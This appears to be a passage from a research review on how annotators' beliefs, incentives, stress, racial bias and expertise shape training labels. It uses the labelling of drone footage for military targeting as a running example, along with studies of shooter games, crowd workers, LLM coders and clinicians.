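Developers can't easily change annotators' beliefs, but they can choose what to ask. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether a developer can collect facts from annotators and then apply a rule to those facts. They recruited 3,373 crowd workers in the United States and Canada and invented a rule for each of four settings.

| Items | An item breaks the rule if it shows any of these | Extra violations when the verdict came from factual labels |
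|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Photos of meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about personal characteristics; threats; obscenity | Less than 8 points |

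Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people saw no rule and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person had ticked at least one feature. In the normative condition, other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.

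In all four settings, the factual labels implied more violations than people found when they judged violations directly, so judging a violation involves more than checking the facts against the rule. The gap was widest where people found the facts hard to judge. For meals, the two conditions differed significantly on 38% of all photos, and on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed.

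Combining three answers could explain part of this, since someone who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time will produce a violation for 14% of harmless items. But it can't explain why people in the normative condition also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. A third group was told what the facts were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office, and still gave significantly different labels from the people who judged violations. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the facts.

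Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and had higher false-positive rates, meaning they more often flagged a violation where people judging directly saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. Whether these classifiers were too harsh depends on whether the direct verdicts are right, which the paper treats as an open question.

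The paper's explanation fits the theory of the criterion. A wrong verdict may hurt someone, so people who give verdicts may attach more weight to false positives than people who only describe facts, and call fewer close cases violations. People gave the benefit of the doubt even though the rules were invented and their verdicts would affect no one. That suggests a verdict on archived footage could also differ from a description of it, even if the annotator knows that no strike will follow.

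Suppose a developer has annotators answer the first two questions about the man beside the motorcycle by labelling the object in his hands and his role. A line of code then turns "rifle" plus "member of the armed group" into "may be attacked". If soldiers behaved like these crowd workers, fewer of them would say that he may be attacked when asked directly, and fewer would call the object a rifle in the first place. The code also cannot account for the man surrendering or for children standing next to him, because neither label records either fact.

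With combatants, however, the gap could run in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with 5% fighters, an annotator who thinks both errors equally bad has a criterion of 2.47. If being asked for a verdict makes a crowd worker count a false positive as twice as bad as a miss, the criterion rises to 2.82. If the same question makes a soldier think of a comrade the man might kill, and the soldier counts a miss as ten times worse than a false positive, the criterion falls to 1.32. The experiment's lesson that developers shouldn't swap one kind of label for the other still applies, but the benefit of the doubt may not transfer, because it depends on whom the annotator is afraid of harming.

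### Pay and the expected answer

*The Consensus Trap* reports that projects commonly choose annotators by their past accuracy, their speed and how rarely they disagree with others. Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, admitted only workers with an approval rating above 98%. Such rules give annotators who care about their income or standing a reason to avoid unusual answers, even without a bonus for agreeing.

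Suppose an annotator earns a bonus B whenever their label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, and expects the colleague to answer "hostile" with probability q. Answering "hostile" earns qB on average, and answering "not hostile" earns (1 − q)B. The annotator therefore expects to earn more by answering "hostile" whenever q is above one half, regardless of whether they think the man in the picture is hostile.

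Most people dislike giving an answer they think is false. If an annotator would pay an amount m to avoid it, and privately thinks the man is a civilian, they will still answer "hostile" when

B(2q − 1) > m

With a ten-cent bonus and q = 0.8, the left side is six cents, so any annotator who values honesty at less than that per frame will give the expected answer.

The bonus does no harm on easy items. An annotator who sees a truck can expect colleagues to see one too, so the honest answer also earns the bonus. The bonus causes trouble when an annotator knows something the others don't. The newcomer who knew about market day would earn nothing for labeling the 15 frames of men riding to market honestly, but could collect the full bonus by calling the men hostile like the rest of the platoon.

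A strict annotator who expects lenient colleagues would likewise do best to adopt their criterion. Agreement would then rise although nobody had become better at telling fighters from civilians. In the worst case, annotators can agree without looking at the pictures. Two honest annotators who each make independent errors on 10% of frames will match on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), while two who both label every frame "not hostile", or both label every frame "hostile", will match every time.

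The evidence about how annotators respond to such incentives is less precise than the arithmetic. *The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the customer wants because they fear losing money. Xu and Jurgens cite research on annotators who choose labels strategically to maximise their pay. Neither review gives an estimate of how many labels a bonus of a given size would change.

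Quality checks can have the same effect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. That is sensible with anonymous crowd workers, some of whom don't read the items. But if the task were labeling footage of a quiet village, a check for identical labels would remove an annotator who looked carefully at every frame and found no fighters.

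Many projects now ask people to confirm or correct labels suggested by a program. *The Consensus Trap* reports that workers tend to accept plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more work. An analyst quickly reviewing a program's "hostile" labels would face the same temptation. Soldiers are more likely to be rewarded with a superior's approval than with cents per frame, but they would still have a reason to give the welcome answer as long as they can guess what it is.

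### Models that keep annotators apart

Instead of merging labels, a developer can train a program to predict who would say what. Davani and colleagues (2022) proposed one way of doing this, which Xu and Jurgens set out in their review. The program has a shared part that turns each item into a summary, followed by a separate output for each annotator. Training minimises

Σ L(pⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for item i, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the program's prediction of that label, and the sum runs over every pair in which annotator j labelled item i. For a new frame, such a multi-annotator network might predict that two annotators would answer "hostile" and a third would not. This recovers each person's labelling habits and points to frames on which the team would split. It works poorly for annotators who have labelled only a few items, and the sum contains nothing about people who never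 labelled any.

Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) models each annotator using individual habits and demographic details. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, and the program predicts the jurors' votes. For a targeting program, a commander might specify four drone operators, four military lawyers and four farmers from the district. One advantage is that somebody has to decide openly whose judgment counts. But the farmers' predicted votes would be unreliable unless a fair number of farmers had labelled footage. Fleisig and colleagues also point out that whoever picks the jury may choose one that confirms their own views.

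Both methods can preserve careless labels along with honest disagreement. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to distinguish the two and infer a separate true label for each group. It assumes that, for each item, an annotator either reports their group's true answer or ignores the item and answers from habit, and it estimates how often each annotator does each. In the simulations, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' real reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per item.

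If a project listed the newcomer to the platoon as a separate group, NUTMEG would no longer have to treat the newcomer's 15 dissenting labels as errors. But with only one member in that group, it would have little basis for distinguishing local knowledge from carelessness. A group of several people who knew the market would help much more. Someone must also sort the annotators into groups before NUTMEG can be used, and a military archive might contain nothing about them except code numbers.

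Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, need only the code numbers. They calculate how well each pair of annotators agreed on the items both labelled, and group annotators who tend to agree. In one dataset, this sorted eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts into three clusters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, programs trained on clusters classified text better than programs trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately. But the researchers measured success against majority-vote labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the programs preserved minority views. The method would find no clusters in the original platoon, because its members agree on every frame.

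### Language models as annotators of conflict

An army might hope to avoid its annotators' biases by giving a language model written definitions. Political scientists already use language models with written instructions, called a codebook, to turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. Their categories can be as sensitive to timing as the rules on direct participation in hostilities. Under one codebook, an activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding.

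In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly small open models on this codebook. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models scored 0.457 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the score to 0.633. But when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the definitions, 21% of the answers on a sample of 312 reports changed. A model's answers could therefore depend on where the definition of "hostile" appears in the instructions, even if a lawyer has drafted that definition carefully.

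Newer models seem to do better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three trained coders and a pool of 165 crowd workers label 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the coders, and clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among all the annotators. The paper recommends using disagreement between models to decide which texts people should review.

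For a military archive, this could be a cheap way to find frames or reports that the definitions leave ambiguous, but it would miss errors that the models share. The three coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students at Harvard. A model that agrees with them as much as they agree with each other might agree much less with a drone crew or with the villagers below.

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested language models on descriptions of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. They compared the models' answers with labels from ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world and has separate categories for battles between armed groups and attacks on civilians. In Cameroon, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model labelled 62 of 339 battles as attacks on civilians, but labelled no attacks on civilians as battles. Two models that the researchers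 had trained further on about 81,000 African events from ACLED made only a handful of errors of either kind.

Inserting the loaded word "unprovoked" into descriptions of Nigerian events changed 21% of the answers from models not trained on ACLED data, compared with 4% for neutral edits. The answers of models trained on that data changed much less. A combatant's report is likely to be full of loaded words, so if an army used a model without such training to label old reports, the labels could reflect the reports' tone rather than the events. The models tested were small and far less capable than the best of late 2026, and stronger ones may be less affected by wording.

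Muki and Owolabi also report that all the models assigned the "attack on civilians" label less often to events involving state forces than to those involving other armed groups. For the two specially trained models, the gap in Nigeria was about 31 percentage points, which the paper interprets as bias in favour of the state. But the further training had taught these models to reproduce ACLED's labels, which they matched on 97% of the events. With 500 events of each kind, the mismatches could change the gap by only about six points, so ACLED's own labels must contain a gap of at least 25 points. Armed groups in Nigeria may really have attacked civilians more often, or the reports behind the labels may have favoured the army.

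Some of the errors can't be explained by an annotator belonging to one side, because a language model's labels can also favour a side. Among events in Nigeria that ACLED classed as attacks on civilians, the share that the Mistral 7B model recognised was 22.5 percentage points lower when state forces were involved.

### Annotators who live in the war

Of the annotators in these studies, the Sudanese peace workers most resemble combatants. Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, recruited six practitioners in Kenya and five in Sudan, who helped define the categories and then labelled thousands of social media posts. The Kenyan team looked for polarising language and the Sudanese team for hate speech. The Sudanese annotators were reading material from an active war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. In interviews, they said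 that trauma and personal ideology inevitably shaped their judgments and that freedom from bias was unachievable.

Their closeness to the war also gave them knowledge that outsiders lacked, such as that an Arabic phrase meaning "the wonderful ones" was being used to express ethnic hatred. A model trained on the Sudanese team's labels scored 0.673 on the test posts, against 0.606 for the best existing Arabic hate-speech model. But it found only 39% of the posts the team had labelled as hateful, and most of the posts it flagged were ones the team had not labelled as hateful. In Kenya, where the training data contained just 70 positive examples, an existing model scored slightly higher than the new one (0.635 against 0.606).

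The Sudanese result may make the new program look better than it is, because the same team had labelled the test posts. A model built elsewhere would score lower for using a different definition of hate speech as well as for missing local slang. If an army's classifier beat a civilian model in such a test, the reason might likewise be only that the test used the army's definitions.

The peace workers' way of handling disagreement is easier to recommend. At least three people labelled each post independently, and the rest of the team reviewed any post labelled polarising or hateful. For targeting, the equivalent would be a second review of every "hostile" label, which would catch some of the false positives that no later attack would reveal. The teams also met to discuss disputed posts, and members said that explaining their reasoning revealed how their jobs and experiences had shaped it.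 They came from different kinds of organisation, including research institutes and activist networks in Sudan. Soldiers from one unit would have less to learn from each other, and a private might hesitate to contradict a captain.

Even the rule for breaking ties can change the criterion. When votes were evenly split, the peace workers' projects recorded the less serious label. AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages that Belay and colleagues used, recorded ties as "hate" in several languages. If four soldiers split evenly over the man beside the motorcycle, the training data would label him "not hostile" under the first rule and "hostile" under the second.

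## Experiments on threat judgments under stress, anger and group bias

People who label posts for pay can take their time, and their mistakes have few consequences for them. Combatants often judge people within seconds, while frightened, angry or short of sleep, and some of those judgments later become labels. Psychologists have studied how such conditions affect judgment mainly by asking students to decide whether a stranger on a screen is holding a gun. Because each decision is either right or wrong, researchers can tell whether participants became worse at distinguishing guns from other objects (a loss of sensitivity) or more willing to say "gun" on weak evidence (a lower criterion). They could not separate the two with ratings of offensive posts.

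### Less evidence for one group

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) used a videogame in which ten Black and ten white men appeared without warning in photographs of parks, stations and streets. Each man held a gun in some pictures and a can, camera, phone or wallet in others. Players pressed one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed ones. In the second of four studies, 44 students, almost all white, had 630 milliseconds for each decision and earned money for points. The researchers excluded five who ran out of time too often.

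| Man on screen | Unarmed men shot | Armed men spared | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 12% | 2.47 | 0.03 |
| Black | 16% | 7% | 2.48 | −0.24 |

A criterion of zero lies midway between the two curves, and a negative one indicates a bias towards shooting. The players could tell guns from wallets equally well for both groups of men, but they required less evidence to shoot a Black man. In signal detection theory, the gap between the two criteria corresponds to doubling the odds that a Black man is armed, or to treating the failure to shoot an armed man as twice as serious when he is Black. In the game, the same share of each group carried guns.

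The scoring complicates the result because it rewarded a lean toward shooting. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. A wrong decision thus scored 50 points less than a right one when the man was armed, and 25 less when he was unarmed. With equal numbers of armed and unarmed men, β is 0.5 and the highest-scoring criterion is about −0.28. Players came close to that criterion for Black men but were too cautious about shooting white men, so part of the bias was a benefit of the doubt given only to white men. An army that scored its annotators by similar rules would rate their labels for the disfavoured group as better than their labels for the other group.

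The table leaves out six pictures that unusually many players misjudged. More than 90% of players shot one unarmed Black man. With those pictures included, players still spared more armed white men than armed Black men, but the difference for unarmed men was no longer significant. The excluded pictures may be the most instructive for anyone labelling footage, because a majority vote would have recorded the unarmed Black man as armed even though the players decided separately and had no common briefing or losses.

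In the third study, with 45 students, the bias appeared in reaction times. It correlated at 0.37 with how strongly the students thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, but not significantly with their own prejudice (0.14) or belief in the stereotype (0.05). This differs from the ratings of offensive posts, where annotators' own beliefs predicted their labels. The fourth study recruited 25 Black and 21 white adults in Denver, and both groups showed the same bias. Some students may have hidden their prejudice, and the samples are small. But if the results hold, an army couldn't remove the bias by screening out soldiers who dislike the local population, and annotators recruited from the village might share some of it.

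Results from other laboratories were mixed, partly because researchers measured bias in five different ways. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, they found that people shot armed Black targets faster, took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed ones and had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets.

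These findings matter most for operational records, because a drone crew's "armed man killed" records a decision made under pressure. If crews with the error rates in the table judged 1,000 men, 50 of them armed, they would record 114 unarmed men as armed if they treated everyone as the players treated white men, and 156 if they treated everyone as the players treated Black men. With the lower criterion that players used for Black men, the crews would also identify two more of the armed men. If they applied that criterion only to men in local dress, a program trained on their records could learn to require less evidence of a weapon before labeling anyone dressed that way as armed. Both counts of false positives are probably too high, because *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* reports that players generally shot fewer unarmed men as guns became rarer in the game,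 although racial bias in their treatment of armed men generally grew.

### Anger and the expectation of a weapon

In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, Baumann and DeSteno (2010) asked whether anger makes people see guns that aren't there. Police1's *Anger sets the stage for seeing threats where none exist* describes the procedure. Students spent seven minutes writing about their daily routine, a happy event or something that had made them angry, but nothing that directly involved guns or violence. They then saw ten white men, each shown four times for 750 milliseconds, twice with a gun and twice with something harmless. They had to identify the object but not decide whether to shoot.

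Angry students mistook harmless objects for guns more often than the reverse, and more often than happy or calm students did. Calm students tended to mistake guns for harmless objects. A further experiment found no such bias among sad or disgusted people, so unpleasant feelings in general don't explain the angry students' errors. Anger can therefore distort even a descriptive label, such as whether the man beside the motorcycle is holding a rifle or a shovel.

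Another experiment showed students a man with a cluster of random dots in his hands instead of an object. They saw the image for 50 milliseconds, believed that it contained a gun or a wallet, and guessed which. Angry students guessed "gun" more often. Baumann and DeSteno also changed how many guns people expected to see. Angry people who expected few lost the bias, and calm people who expected many acquired it.

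This makes the briefing important for annotators who work on stored footage. If an officer tells calm annotators that the valley is full of fighters, they may label the footage as angry annotators would. An accurate figure for how rare fighters are might offset some of the effect of anger.

The effect doesn't appear in every task. Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, found that angry students identified objects more slowly than calm students, especially harmless objects, but no less accurately. The race of a face shown before the object affected neither speed nor accuracy. These results are a reason to be cautious about the size of both biases, though they aren't a direct failure to replicate Baumann and DeSteno's findings, because the design was different. Bill Lewinski, a police researcher who has interviewed well over 1,000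 officers about shootings, objects in the Police1 article that officers who shoot by mistake are usually frightened rather than angry.

### Fear and revenge

In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011) compared fear with the wish for revenge. They had 249 students, none of Arab or Middle Eastern background, imagine an ambush in a hostile city, a chance to retaliate against a fighter who had ambushed a friend, or a visit to a foreign market. The students then labelled faces "enemy" or "friend" in a simulation of what US soldiers faced in Iraq. A letter E or F flashed over each face for 50 milliseconds or less and always gave the right answer. The researchers stressed that ethnicity, sex and expression carried no information.

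Students who had imagined the ambush read the letters more accurately than those who had imagined revenge, but both groups leaned further than the market group towards calling Arab men enemies. Neither shared the market group's suspicion of angry Western faces. The lean towards calling calm Western faces friends was about twice as large as the lean towards calling angry Arab faces enemies. As in the shooter game, much of the bias was leniency towards the students' own side. Annotators with this bias would miss fighters who resembled their own people as well as mislabelling civilians who didn't.

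A frightened annotator might therefore do well on an accuracy test while making most of their false positives among one group. The evidence for this is fairly weak, partly because imagining a friend's death is a poor substitute for living through it. The statistical tests also treated the faces, not the students, as the sample, so they support conclusions about other faces better than about other people.

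Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) studied threat detection after the Boston Marathon bombings by showing people images of the attack with either a negative or a positive framing. In a shooting game, those who saw the negative version were worse at distinguishing guns from other objects but were no more biased towards shooting. Within that group, sensitivity fell more in people whom the bombings had affected more strongly. In the shock experiment described earlier, by contrast, threat slightly improved sensitivity without changing the criterion.

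Papini (2021), in *The impact of prior and ongoing threat on the false alarm threshold*, did find that during an ongoing threat, people needed less anger in a face before they mistook it for a danger signal. When the task was to tell one person from another, a threat that had already passed also lowered the threshold. This matters for lists of known enemy members, because the person deciding whether the man in a photograph is the man on the list may do so long after leaving the front.

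Fear has raised sensitivity, lowered it or shifted the threshold, depending on the task, so a developer who knew that frightened people had labelled a file wouldn't know which correction to apply.

### Lost sleep

In a staged test, severely stressed and sleep-deprived Norwegian military students were ordered to fire live ammunition at humanoid dummies, but the targets were actually people. Fifty-nine per cent fired. All the others said they held fire because they had noticed people in the target area, but only one of them tried to warn the rest. Sleep loss alone may not explain the 59%, since the students were also under stress and had an order to shoot. For labelling, the failure to warn is more worrying than the shooting, because a record of a real operation might include the shots but omit the doubts of everyone who had seen what was wrong.

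The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009) describes an experiment that better isolates the effect of sleep. Forty-nine cadets at West Point, the US military academy, performed a classification task twice, 24 hours apart. The 28 who slept in between improved from 74% to 78.3% correct, while accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points among the 21 who stayed awake. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether tired cadets leaned towards one answer.

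The work of remote image analysts may be especially vulnerable to sleep loss because it requires vigilance. Miller, Matsangas and Shattuck (2007), in *Fatigue and its Effect on Performance in Military Environments*, conclude that sleep loss does particular damage to tasks of this kind. They describe a nine-day exercise in which soldiers slept three hours a night or less. Performance on vigilance and thinking tasks fell to half its earlier level, while physical performance barely changed. Motivation only partly compensates for lost sleep. In experiments on chronic sleep loss, only the most deprived people reported feeling sleepy, so an analyst may sincerely claim to be alert after a week of night shifts. None of these experiments tested drone image analysts, and they can't show how many labels such strain would change.

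Tired people may also overlook a legal or moral question that they could have answered. *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, by Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik, tested officers in a ship simulator both rested and short of sleep. The officers were much worse at foreseeing moral and tactical problems when they lacked sleep. *Battlefield ethics training* cites another study in which tired people took longer over moral decisions but decided no worse. If both results apply to annotators, a labelling form should ask whether the man might be surrendering, because a tired annotator may not think of it unprompted.

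### What training changes

Police officers have shown less bias than civilians when deciding whether to shoot in the shooter game. Training may not help them respond faster to pictures that contradict the stereotype, such as an unarmed Black man, but it seems to help them apply a steadier criterion for shooting. An experiment that trained college students supported this explanation. Professional annotators might therefore label with less bias than the students in these experiments, even if they hold the same associations.

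Realistic exercises have produced less reassuring results. In a police simulation, *A Reasonable Officer* (2022) found that 27.9% of participants made at least one error with lethal force. Twenty-five shot a bystander who pulled out a phone and said they were filming. Fourteen, including five of the same participants, shot a person who held a knife and was threatening self-harm. Those who shot the bystander made a factual mistake, but those who shot the person with the knife could have seen the knife correctly and still made what the paper considers the wrong judgment.

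The odds of that second error rose by 37% with each level of training and by 12% with each year of service. Over ten years of service, the yearly increase roughly triples the odds. Experience may have made these officers too quick to shoot, or it may have taught them a different rule about knives. If it taught them a different rule, the "error" partly measures their disagreement with the researchers, and an army that hired experienced people to label footage would get labels shaped by their rule as well as their skill.

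A person's behaviour can also lead others to treat him as armed. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (2021) tested 24 people before a close-combat course, using non-lethal ammunition. All 24 fired at an armed attacker. Six also fired at an unarmed role player who acted aggressively, and two fired at one who was passive, although both unarmed players were told to obey every command. The numbers are small, but a drone crew could similarly record a man as armed because he runs or shouts.

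Drills may also teach unhelpful expectations. In *Examining cognition in action* (2025), participants had one second to respond to each of 25 armed and 5 unarmed figures. Laboratory tests of attention predicted how well they did, which could help an army choose its annotators. But if an annotator who weighed both errors equally expected the same ratio in the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 people were fighters, their criterion would fall from 2.47 to about 0.2. They would then mark about 400 civilians as fighters instead of 6. Soldiers may well know that a drill doesn't reflect real proportions, and a labelling team could tell them the right ones.

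### When an annotator can pause the picture

Extra time seems to remove many of these errors. In Correll and colleagues' first study, 40 students had 850 milliseconds instead of 630. They made only 4% of decisions incorrectly, and the gap between their criteria for Black and white men was 0.08 instead of 0.27. The studies also rewarded players differently, so time may not explain the whole change. In Baumann and DeSteno's final experiment, angry students could reconsider each answer for as long as they liked, without seeing the picture again, and they corrected enough mistakes to match the error rate of calm students. An analyst who can replay stored footage should therefore avoid most errors caused by haste.

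Replaying footage helps only if it shows enough detail to identify the object. An object that covers six pixels will still cover six pixels on the tenth viewing, so the annotator has to guess, much like the students who were shown random dots. Anger influenced the students' guesses through their expectations, and more time would not have helped because there was nothing in the dots to find. When annotators have time to deliberate, the bias is therefore likely to be concentrated in the ambiguous frames.

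Intelligence staff may spend weeks compiling a list of enemy members, so experiments on split-second decisions are least relevant to labels based on such a list. Overestimating the number of members could still affect the list, as could accepting a weaker match to a known face.

Operational records differ because the decision comes before the writing. A crew may have an hour to complete a report, but it describes a man they judged in seconds. A gunner who has just killed that man has far more reason to stand by the first impression than the angry students did, who corrected themselves when an experimenter invited them to and nothing depended on the answer. When a developer later pairs the report with the footage, the resulting label looks exactly like one an analyst considered for ten minutes.

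## Studies of disagreement between experts

Most of these experiments used students or crowd workers, and an army would probably reply that its own analysts know what they are looking at. Hospitals hope the same of the experienced specialists whose labels they use to train classifiers, and medical researchers have measured how often those specialists agree.

### Eleven consultants, eleven classifiers

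*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital, who had each rated the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot gave six readings these doctors regularly use: heart rate, blood pressure, two measures of oxygen and the doses of two drugs. The consultants' agreement on these snapshots, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.383, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

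The researchers trained one classifier per consultant and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died within the hour. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The classifiers agreed less about patients who were about to leave alive (Fleiss' kappa of 0.174) than about those about to die (0.267). Other training algorithms gave similar results.

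Two of the consultants labelled consistently enough for a classifier to reproduce their answers fairly well, but they used the scale very differently. Of the 60 patients, consultant 2 put six in category E and two in the middle category, C, while consultant 8 put one in E and 22 in C. The classifier trained on consultant 2's labels put 11.2% of the new patients in E, compared with 1.5% for the one trained on consultant 8's. This looks more like a difference in criterion than in skill, though the study didn't separate the two. A hospital that had asked only one of these consultants would not have seen the difference.

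To merge the labels, Sylolypavan and colleagues first tried a majority vote of all 11 consultants. The resulting classifier scored 0.254 (1 is perfect) on the new patients. They then measured how "learnable" each consultant's labels were, meaning how well a classifier trained on them could reproduce them. A majority vote of only the consultants with the most learnable labels produced a classifier that scored 0.438, better than almost every classifier trained on a single consultant's labels. In one later test with five hours of readings per patient, the advantage was slight.

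The likely reason is that some consultants applied their own rules unevenly, so leaving them out removed noise. In targeting, the same filter could do harm. A program needs only one cue, the motorcycle, to reproduce the labels of the platoon that called every rider hostile. The newcomer's labels drew on knowledge of market day, which was not in the frames, so a program given only the frames would reproduce them less well. Selecting for learnability would therefore favour the platoon's crude prejudice. The medical researchers could tell that their filter had helped only because they knew which patients had died.

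The study is also small, with few E labels to learn from, and most of the classifiers performed poorly. The consultants had rated how ill each patient was, but the test was to predict who would die or leave within the hour, so some of the errors may come from this difference.

More expertise seems to bring more agreement. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, a measure of agreement on correct answers rose from 0.46 among trainee dermatologists to 0.64 among qualified ones and 0.80 among nail specialists, although the margins of error overlap. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* also reports that people with more education and training agreed more in their judgments of wounds. An army could therefore expect experienced analysts to agree more than recruits, but it is harder to say whether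 they would converge on the truth or on a habit of their unit.

### When discussion helps

A team can resolve disagreements by majority vote or by discussing each disputed case until everyone agrees, which is one form of adjudication. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two methods on nearly 2,000 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists separately graded each photograph for damage from diabetes, then discussed every one on which they differed. Individually, the specialists had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that their final consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have detected 88.1% and missed the 11.9% that were identified only through discussion.

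Three other eye doctors graded the same photographs, and a specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the doctors had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens. If two of three doctors miss a microaneurysm, the majority grade won't reflect it, but in a discussion the third can point it out. The discussions also revealed that some of the specialists had used the wrong rule for a related condition, counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre of vision as the protocol allowed.

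Krause and colleagues compared the vote of three specialists with the consensus the same three reached after discussion, so the figures show how much discussion changed the vote but don't prove that each change was right. The changes were probably right for microaneurysms, since anyone with the training can look again. The same would be true of the man beside the motorcycle if a private noticed a shovel blade in a later frame, because the private could show it to the captain, who would have to account for it.

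If the dispute is about whether the man is a courier for the armed group, nobody can point to evidence in the picture, so the person who sounds most certain or outranks the others may settle it. Some medical projects openly use rank to settle disagreements. Krause and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a third, generally more senior, grader decides the label when two others disagree. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that such a "super expert" always exists in intensive care, but their evidence is indirect, because the hospital's labels were anonymous and they couldn't tell who was senior.

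### Keeping the doubt

Some disagreements remain after discussion because the picture doesn't contain enough information to settle them. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) call this inherent uncertainty and distinguish it from annotation uncertainty, which more annotators or better training could reduce. In their case study, dermatologists had listed likely diagnoses for photographs of skin, choosing from 419 conditions. For one photograph, one of six dermatologists named only melanoma, a dangerous cancer, while two ranked haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first.

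Stutz and colleagues keep a range of plausible answers instead of a single winner. Take the earlier frame in which three of five annotators saw a rifle and two saw a shovel. Let λ be the probability that "rifle" would deserve if the annotators' opinions were perfectly reliable evidence. One of the paper's models, cut down to two labels, gives λ a beta distribution with parameters 0.6γ and 0.4γ, where γ expresses how far the analyst trusts the annotators. The certainty of the label "rifle" is then

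P(λ > 0.5)

This comes to 69% with γ = 5 and 92% with γ = 50. Because the right value of γ is hard to determine, Stutz and colleagues recommend trying several.

With a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of the skin cases had a certainty well below 100%. The measured accuracy of a classifier could vary by up to four percentage points, depending on which plausible set of labels the researchers treated as true. When they sorted the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, certainty rose on average but many cases remained in doubt. An army that replaced a long list of roles with "threat" and "no threat" would probably still have ambiguous frames.

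A program can also express doubt by giving a set of possible answers, but majority votes cause problems here too. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) tuned such sets on majority-vote labels to cover 72% of cases, and found that they fell short by 10% on average when tested against what the experts had actually said. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) also objects to using single labels in testing, because they favour programs that match the forced answer over programs that express realistic doubt.

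None of this helps when the annotators have no doubts. If all five had said "rifle", the model above would give a certainty of 100% whatever the value of γ. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it assumes that annotators judge independently.

Specialists sometimes decline to judge. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to judge in only 318. If people labelling drone footage had no "can't tell" option, they would have to give an answer for every frame, and a developer could not tell which answers were guesses.

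### Examiners who contradict themselves

Two experts may disagree only because each is inconsistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each repeat 25 fingerprint comparisons they had made about seven months earlier, without telling them that they had seen the pairs before. Each pair consisted of a mark like those left at crime scenes and a print from a known person. The examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive.

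They repeated 89.1% of their correct matches and about 90% of their correct exclusions. How difficult they found a decision was a good predictor of whether they would repeat it.

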